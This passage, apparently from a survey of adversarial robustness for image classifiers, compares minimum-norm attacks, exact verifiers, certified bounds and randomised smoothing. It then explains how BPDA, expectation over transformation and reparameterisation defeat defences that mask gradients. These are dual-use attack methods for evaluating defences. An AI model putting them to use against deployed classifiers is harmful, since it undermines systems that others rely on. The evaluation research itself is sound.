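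The ranking of networks by robust accuracy can change with the perturbation budget, because their accuracy curves can cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, and one trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together has 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network has the higher robust accuracy.

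To see how often rankings change with the perturbation budget, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten $\ell_2$ budgets. Seventeen moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences ranked under $\ell_\infty$ moved by at least two. Some of this movement may be noise, since each evaluation used 1,000 images and neighbouring defences can differ by less than a point. The ranges also include budgets other than the customary ones. Under $\ell_\infty$, the researchers saw only one pair of curves cross above the customary budget, so the usual $\ell_\infty$ rankings are less fragile than one would conclude from these counts.

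The choice of norm changes the ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 defence with the best $\ell_\infty$ curve came 16th out of 20 under $\ell_2$. A network trained against $\ell_1$ attacks came third under $\ell_2$ and 16th under $\ell_\infty$.

### Which attacks come closest

The curves also make it possible to compare attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They combined the smallest perturbations that any attack had found into one reference curve for each network. Their optimality score for an attack $a$ is

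$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*},$$

where $A_a$ is the area under the attack's curve, $A_*$ is the area under the reference curve, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image.

An attack can score high even if its perturbations are noticeably larger than the best known ones. The area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$ equals the average perturbation size, with sizes above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose a network labels all unaltered images correctly, its most robust image needs a perturbation of 2.0, and the best known perturbations average 0.5. An attack whose perturbations average 0.6, or 20% more, still scores $(2.0 - 0.6)/(2.0 - 0.5) \approx 93\%$.

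On CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for the top score under $\ell_2$ with 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. Under $\ell_\infty$, the targeted version of Auto-PGD led with 97.6%. Although Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, it matched or beat the specialised attacks when used with the doubling and bisection described above. Foolbox's DeepFool scored only 40.6% under $\ell_2$ and 46.8% under $\ell_\infty$. FGSM with a separate budget search for each image reached 62.9% under $\ell_\infty$, so DeepFool no longer had the advantage it showed in the 2015 comparison. The Carlini–Wagner attack scored 62.5% under $\ell_\infty$, but the pass limit severely handicapped it because it normally runs thousands of steps for each constant.

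An attack's implementation could matter more than the choice of attack. Under $\ell_1$, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26% because it uses five restarts by default and ran out of passes before trying small budgets. On ImageNet under $\ell_2$, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% with its default cross-entropy loss, while the AdvLib version scored 95.9% with its default DLR loss. Reports of a minimum should therefore name the library and settings as well as the attack.

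### Ensembles with a fixed cost

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, which suggests combining several. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination for a given amount of computation. They took seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius as FMN does, and added restarts and targeted runs. Of 30 published defences, they used 17 to choose the combinations and held out the other 13 for testing.

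The selection starts with no attacks. At each stage it gives one attack more queries (forward or backward passes), choosing the change that raises the average optimality score most per query. It records the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. At 4,000 queries, the $\ell_2$ combination consists of four attacks, two of them with restarts.

AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets per network and interpolated between them to get a curve. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out defences the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack:

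| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget, 12,000 queries | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble's strongest result is under $\ell_2$. At the usual perturbation budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to about 7,000. The largest difference at 12,000 queries was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under $\ell_\infty$, the norm used in most published robustness claims, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual perturbation budget. The whole-curve scores were mostly above 98% for both methods, and AutoAttack's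 depend on interpolation, so the differences in robust accuracy are easier to interpret.

All attacks in the ensembles follow gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they do not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases.

They also propose a shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established one's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. The new defence cannot beat the established one's current estimate. This does not prove that the established defence is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound, which a better attack might lower.

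### When to report a minimum and when a robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget is the right metric when the threat model sets the budget, or when the result must be comparable with published results, most of which use standard budgets. Measuring it also takes less compute, because the attack can stop at the first wrong label, whereas a search for the smallest perturbation must continue. For $\ell_\infty$ claims at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack is still the better starting point.

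Minimum perturbations are more informative when there is no reason to prefer one budget or when two defences may lose robustness at different rates. The best way to present them is to plot the whole curve of accuracy against budget. If space allows only one number, the median is easy to interpret because it is the budget at which half the images are mislabelled. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a budget but gives every budget equal weight, including those large enough to change what the image shows.

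An average minimum perturbation should be reported with the attack's success rate. In the Carlini–Wagner comparison, FGSM had an average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.029 for random CIFAR-10 targets, but it reached the target for only 51% of the images, and the average left out the rest. An attack that fails on all the difficult images can therefore have a smaller average than one that succeeds on every image. An untargeted attack with no limit on perturbation size should change the label of every image, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack or its code.

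## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

In the two-pixel example, bisection came within 1% of the exact minimum. For a real network, the minimum is usually unknown, and an attack gives only an upper bound on it. Finding how far below that bound the minimum could lie requires a certified lower bound, which comes from a proof.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. The search for an adversarial example within an $\ell_\infty$ budget has this form. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and one that did would make all other NP-complete problems solvable in polynomial time too.

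The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A version of it for images uses one pixel value $x_i$ for each true-or-false variable. The original image is uniformly grey, with every value at 0.5, and the budget is 0.5, so each value can reach 0 (false) or 1 (true). The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - x_A - x_B - (1 - x_C)\bigr).$$

When the values are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. A second expression, $x_i - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)$, is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network adds up the clause values, subtracts the second expression for every pixel value, and changes its label only if the total equals the number of clauses. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

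One forward pass confirms an adversarial example, but nobody knows a comparably short check, valid for all networks, that none exists.

Even approximating the size of the smallest perturbation is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest $\ell_1$ perturbation that is within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true value, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth with $n$ and doesn't guarantee this factor for any particular size. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification remains NP-hard even for networks only four neurons wide that repeatedly process their own output.

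These hardness theorems are about the worst case. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves a similar result for perturbations confined to a box and states that the problem is hard for some weights. The weights in such proofs encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs would produce them. Daniely and Schacham proved that following the gradient finds a close adversarial example in networks with random weights. The hardness theorems therefore rule out a fast method that is exact for every network, but they don't establish how well PGD works on the networks that people train, or that an exact search must be slow on any particular network.

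### Encoding one ReLU

Everything in a ReLU network except the ReLUs is linear. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $z^+ = \max(0,z)$ has two phases, active ($z \ge 0$ and $z^+ = z$) and inactive ($z \le 0$ and $z^+ = 0$). Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find the smallest $\ell_\infty$ adversarial perturbation compatible with those phases or show that there is none. With $n$ ReLUs there are $2^n$ combinations of phases, and exact methods differ mainly in how many combinations they avoid checking.

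A general satisfiability solver can treat each ReLU as an if-then-else statement and try both phases. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, postpones that choice. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and at first allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, using the operations of the simplex method for linear programming, and splits a ReLU into its two phases only when repeated corrections fail. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Although these networks have only five inputs, verifying one data point could take a few hours, according to Weng and colleagues.

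Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole-number values, instead gives each ReLU a switch $a$. Suppose one already knows that the ReLU's input lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$ for every allowed perturbation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, then write the ReLU as

$$z^+ \ge 0,\quad z^+ \ge z,\quad z^+ \le h a,\quad z^+ \le z - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

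When $l = -1$ and $h = 3$, there are two cases. If $a = 0$, the first and third conditions force the output to be 0, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force the output to equal $z$. The conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The solver uses a procedure called branch and bound. It first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This allows more outputs than the network can produce. At $z = 0$, for example, the true output is 0, but the looser problem allows anything from 0 to 0.75. If the correct class still scores highest for every allowed perturbation under these looser conditions, the image is robust and the search ends. Otherwise the solver sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, solves both smaller problems, and continues in the same way until it has a proof or a genuine adversarial example.

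Tight values of $l$ and $h$ greatly reduce the running time. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced $l$ and $h$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of the two magnitudes, the time rose to 4,598 seconds. Tight bounds also show that many ReLUs cannot change phase within the budget, and those need no switch. The network had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 could change phase at a budget of 0.1. Another network of the same architecture, trained on PGD examples, had 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The number of ReLUs that can change phase thus predicts the running time better than the size of the network does.

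### Attacks compared with exact minima

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and labelled 97% of images correctly. They attacked each of ten images towards all nine wrong labels. Starting from the attack's result, they ran Reluplex at successively smaller budgets, as in bisection, until they located the minimum to within 0.001. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained on PGD examples.

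Weng and colleagues also compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex, on 100 images and two even smaller networks. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ sizes:

| MNIST network | Cases solved exactly | Attack | True minimum | Minimum below the attack's result by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 20 neurons | 100 | 0.0806 | 0.0777 | 4% |
| Three layers of 20 neurons | 100 | 0.0811 | 0.0682 | 16% |
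| Layers of 24 neurons, ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 12% |
| Layers of 24 neurons, PGD training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 12% |

The percentages for the 20-neuron networks compare the two averages, while those for the 24-neuron networks average the gaps of individual cases.

The attack was therefore close to optimal on average, but not in every case. Carlini and colleagues often found a true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's perturbation, and for one image of a 9 the gap ranged from 21% to 47% across the target labels. In the worst cases, gradient descent initially moved away from the closest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. It found the true minimum when given a small initial step towards it, but random initial steps did not help much. If the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others on the same image.

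For the ordinary network, the result covers only the easier cases. Reluplex ran out of time on 52 of the 90, and the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 on the 38 cases Reluplex finished, compared with 0.063 on all 90. On the unfinished cases, the gap between the attack's perturbations and the true minimum could be larger or smaller than 12%.

The attack measured the effect of training accurately. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, PGD training raised the true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the attack's estimates rose by a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the minimum by about the same proportion for both networks, so it still ranked them correctly.

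### PGD compared with exact robust accuracy

When an attack overestimates an image's minimum perturbation, the error affects robust accuracy only if the budget lies between the true minimum and the attack's result. Whether a 12% error matters therefore depends on how many images have a minimum just below the budget. Tjeng and colleagues measured this by running PGD and their exact verifier on the same networks, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. All the networks had undergone some form of robust training. "Certified training" in the table means minimising a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

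| Network and training | ReLUs | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, certified training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| MNIST, certified training | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
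| MNIST, certified training | 48,064 | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |

A range means that the verifier reached its time limit on some images. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack. On the 400-ReLU network, PGD missed about one in eight vulnerable images, but this overstated robust accuracy by only 0.7 points because few images were vulnerable.

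Tjeng and colleagues grouped images by their exact minimum perturbation and ran PGD on each from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget. PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. When the closest adversarial example is near the edge of the allowed set, few others fit inside the set, so this region is likely to be small.

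Robust training increases the size of the minimal perturbation for many images, often to near the training budget, which is usually also the test budget. PGD is therefore least reliable at the budgets evaluators most often use. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that the minimal perturbations for as many images as possible are just within the budget, which would make the network look robust under PGD when it isn't.

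PGD with a single start is a weak version of the attack, and restarts, margin losses or AutoAttack would have found some of the adversarial examples it missed. These figures show how much a basic PGD evaluation can miss, but they overstate how much the best current attacks miss.

### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A proof that needs less computation bounds how fast the margin can fall. If the margin is $m$ at the original image and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can change the label. $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations it is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the margin's gradient in the region considered.

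In the two-pixel example, the margin is $g = 0.06 - 0.4u + 0.1v - 5uv$ and its gradient is $(-0.4-5v,\ 0.1-5u)$. If neither value changes by more than $r$, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is at most $(0.4+5r) + (0.1+5r) = 0.5+10r$. The margin therefore stays positive as long as

$$0.06 - r\,(0.5 + 10r) > 0,$$

which holds up to $r = 0.056$. The true minimum of 0.0836 is about 50% larger than this certified bound. Someone who did not know it would know only that it lies between 0.056 and the 0.0844 that bisection found.

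The simplest Lipschitz constant for a deep network is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. The resulting lower bound on the minimal perturbation is valid but very pessimistic, because it assumes that the directions of greatest stretch line up from layer to layer. Weng and colleagues computed an average bound of 0.0026 for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, while the attack's perturbations averaged 0.129. Adding a third layer lowered the bound to 0.00007, even though the attack needed slightly larger perturbations.

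Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers. Sampling the gradient at many points and taking the largest value gives an estimate rather than a proven bound, because the samples may miss the steepest point. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) reports that a lower bound on the minimal perturbation estimated this way often exceeds the size of a known adversarial perturbation, which a valid bound cannot do. Khan and colleagues also used random samples to limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Their best MNIST classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, and they correctly describe this robustness as empirical rather than certified.

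### Bound propagation

Bound propagation tracks the range of possible values through the calculation. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, takes the worst case of each term separately. In the two-pixel example, $-0.4u$ is at least $-0.4r$, $0.1v$ is at least $-0.1r$ and $-5uv$ is at least $-5r^2$. The margin is therefore at least $0.06 - 0.5r - 5r^2$, which is positive up to $r = 0.070$.

This improves on 0.056 but is still below 0.0836, because no single perturbation is worst for all three terms. The second term is lowest when $v$ is negative, while the first and third are lowest when $u$ and $v$ are both positive. Dividing the square into four quarters by the signs of $u$ and $v$ partly fixes this. The quarter where both are positive now gives the lowest bound, $0.06 - 0.4r - 5r^2$, and the certified radius rises to 0.076. Finer divisions would bring it arbitrarily close to 0.0836. Branch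 and bound improves its estimates in the same way, but on a real network the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

For neural networks, linear bounds usually work better than intervals because they remember how neurons depend on the same pixels. When a ReLU may be active or inactive, Weng and colleagues place it between two parallel lines,

$$\frac{h}{h-l}\,z \;\le\; z^+ \;\le\; \frac{h}{h-l}\,(z - l).$$

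With $l=-1$ and $h=3$, the output lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value within the budget follows from the formula for linear classifiers. The method first finds $l$ and $h$ for every neuron with the same calculation, working layer by layer from the input. A binary search then finds the largest budget at which the lower bound on the margin stays positive.

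Computing the certified radius took 0.16 seconds per image for the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. On the networks small enough for Reluplex, the certified radius was two to three times smaller than the true minimum, but computing it was more than 10,000 times faster than running Reluplex. On larger networks, the certified radius can only be compared with the attack. It averaged 0.031 with two layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.022 with three, while the attack's perturbations averaged 0.129 and 0.148. The true minimum lies somewhere between the two values, which differ by a factor of about four with two layers and almost seven with three. On small networks the attack came much closer to the true minimum than the certified radius did, so most of this gap is probably due to the certified radius being too small.

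The tightness of a bound also depends on the network's weights. Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that the robust accuracy of one MNIST network with 500 ReLUs was between 69.2% and 85.6%. They then set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero and rescaled the others. This narrowed the range to between 81.7% and 85.0%, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered images. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a network being hard to analyse rather than easy to attack.

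### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's layers, but it applies to a new classifier. This smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

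$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

changes the smoothed classifier's label. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The top label loses probability fastest if the region where the network returns it ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its probability then falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, while the runner-up's can rise at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. These two values are equal at $r = R$, the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $R$ is 0.64 when $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, and 1.16 when $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$.

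The method works for networks of any size because it only needs the labels they return. In practice one estimates the probabilities from samples, which requires many forward passes, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Khan and colleagues mention a classifier, based on distances to learned example images, that can certify a whole test set in about the time smoothing takes for one CIFAR-10 image. Smoothing also doesn't show how close PGD came to the minimum for the original network, because the certificate covers only the smoothed one.

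### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN placed first among the seven ranked tools. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, and tightens its bounds by gradient ascent. Gradients can therefore help prove that no adversarial perturbation exists as well as help find one. NeuralSAT, which builds on satisfiability solving, came second.

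The verification competition's benchmarks included image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and the much larger VGG-16 network. Whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its perturbation sizes, so a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool can verify it at the sizes customary for attacks. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. At that rate, a CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images could take up to 600 hours. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

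High certified accuracy often requires a network designed for the certificate, which can lower accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at 8/255, but it labelled only 27.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Khan and colleagues cite a more accurate classifier based on learned examples, with 80.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 40.5% certified accuracy. The 40.5% figure is not comparable with results at 8/255 because that certificate uses a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a pixel norm.

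### How well the evidence supports PGD

For small networks with ordinary or PGD training, the exact comparisons support the claim that gradient attacks come close to the minimum on average. Carlini and colleagues took their result as support for the conjecture of a universal first-order adversary, but they tested the Carlini–Wagner attack. The evidence for PGD at a fixed budget is weaker. With basic settings, PGD missed about 12% of the vulnerable images on the smallest PGD-trained network and up to 43% after certified training.

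For large, ordinarily trained networks, white-box attacks already reduce accuracy to nearly zero at the usual perturbation budgets, so a better attack could not lower it much further. The size of the minimum perturbation is much less certain, because the available lower bounds are several times smaller than the perturbations the attacks find.

Optimality matters most for large adversarially trained networks, where there is the least proof of it. The evidence comes from attacks. PGD runs from different starts reach similar loss values, and the long series of attacks that Xie and colleagues ran mostly lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures only slightly. Scionis and colleagues object that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack offers no way to tell which. Agreement between attacks is also weaker evidence if they tend to fail on the same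 images. Carlini and colleagues found that attacks aimed at different target labels tended to fail on the same images, where the gradient initially led away from the closest adversarial example. It is reasonable to expect that well-run attacks on these networks are accurate to within a few percentage points, but nobody has proved it.

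## Recognising and repairing an attack that fails

When PGD leaves most test images correctly labelled, either few adversarial examples exist within the budget or the search has missed them. On PGD-trained networks, a weak attack usually overstates robust accuracy by a few percentage points. A defence that interferes with the gradient can make the attack miss almost every adversarial example, as defensive distillation did. The evaluator therefore has to work out what might be blocking the search, fix the attack and run it again.

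Gradient masking means that a model's gradients fail to lead to adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. A network can learn it, as seems to have happened to the CIFAR-10 network that resisted FGSM but failed completely under PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They call the result obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds:

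- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence puts the image through a long loop of calculations, so that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on the way back.

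### A stand-in for the backward pass

Many defences place a preprocessor $g$ in front of a trained classifier $f$ and return the label of $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor should remove a perturbation but otherwise change the image little, so $g(x) \approx x$. Suppose $g$ rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel value rarely changes the rounded value, so the derivative of $g$ is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of $f$ by this zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

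Athalye and colleagues run the real $g$ on the forward pass and pretend on the backward pass that $g$ is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker computes the gradient of $f$ at the rounded image and uses it to update the unrounded image. This works because the rounding function is flat only over short distances. Over longer distances, its output rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 increase in input, so its average slope is 1.

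Consider an image with pixel values $(0.52, 0.50)$ and a budget of 0.06. Let the margin be $0.15 - z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the rounded values. The gradient of $f$'s margin is $(-1, 1)$ everywhere, so the attack raises the first value and lowers the second. With steps of 0.02 it proceeds as follows:

| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0.50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
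| 1 | (0.54, 0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.46) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.44) | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.05 |

The first step has no effect on the classifier's output, but the attack continues using the stand-in gradient, and the label changes at step three. The forward pass has to include the rounding, because without it an attacker would compute a margin of 0.01 at the last point and record a failure, even though the real classifier mislabels that image.

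The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeps the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, replaces any layer that lacks a usable derivative with a similar function that has one. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns the pixel value 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000, and the replacement function turns each jump from 0 to 1 into a ramp. Because the resulting gradient is approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the replacement on both passes, but this failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another.

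### Averaging over the randomness

Some defences resize the image by a random amount, switch off random neurons or add noise. The label then depends on a random choice $t$ as well as on the image. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of $t$ but not the value that the defence will draw next, and a perturbation that suits one draw may fail on another. The attacker should therefore raise the average loss, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

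$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[L(t(x), y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[\nabla_x L(t(x), y)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x), y).$$

This method is known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one entry of the average gradient is 0.2 and single draws scatter around it normally with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 25 draws 84%, and the average of 100 draws 98%. Each extra draw requires another forward and backward pass. With ten draws per step, Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that switched off neurons at random.

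A randomised classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In their strictest test, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label on all ten runs.

### A change of variables

Other defences search for a clean-looking image close to the input and classify it instead. The search may run for many rounds, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one derivative for each round. Over 50 rounds, a gradient that shrinks by 20% per round falls to about 1/70,000 of its original size, while one that grows by 20% per round becomes about 9,100 times as large.

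The attacker can avoid the loop by considering only images that it leaves alone. This takes a differentiable function $h$ with

$$x = h(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \;\text{ for every } z.$$

The defended classifier then satisfies $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attacker can follow the gradient of $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$ without differentiating $g$. If the defence looks for the closest image that a generative network can produce, that network can serve as $h$. The attacker must still keep $h(z)$ within the perturbation budget around the original image, and the method relies on the loop leaving $h(z)$ unchanged.

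### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. Each one contradicts what a working attack should produce:

- A single step succeeds more often than many steps. In a white-box setting, an iterative attack should be strictly stronger than a one-step attack. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker is free to ignore the gradient and run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack cannot be the weaker one.
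- Some images keep their correct label under an unlimited budget. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely, so every surviving image is a failure of the search.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random directions are far less effective than a useful gradient, so a search through 100,000 or more random points should not do better.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate. The larger allowed set contains the smaller one, and a much larger set should contain noticeably more adversarial examples.

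The rounding example would trigger the fourth sign. PGD with the true gradient stays wherever it starts, but the classifier mislabels about 2% of the points in the allowed square, so a random sample of 200 points would almost certainly include a mislabelled one. The *k*-winners-take-all network that Croce and Hein tested shows the second sign clearly, since the gradient-free Square Attack lowered its robust accuracy 12 points further than Auto-PGD did. On the PGD-trained MNIST network the gap was only two points, which is a reason to strengthen the gradient attack but doesn't discredit the defence.

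### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model that each paper had set for itself. One of the six proposed a detector of adversarial examples, which its developers had not intended as a complete defence. The table covers the other defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Its last two columns give accuracy under attack, with a dash where Athalye and colleagues don't state the original figure:

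| Defence | Images | Obstacle | Original evaluation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | jumps in the encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | jumps in the encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Compression, patch replacement and similar changes | ImageNet | non-differentiable and partly random steps | over 60% | 0% |
| Random switching-off of neurons | CIFAR-10 | randomness | – | 0% |
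| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | long search loop | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | long search loop | – | 55% |

Some of the original evaluations already contained signs that the attack was failing. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary PGD-trained network reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while its developers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Random resizing had been tested against attacks on a small, fixed set of random patterns, and its developers had dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the whole distribution of patterns produced the chosen wrong label for every image.

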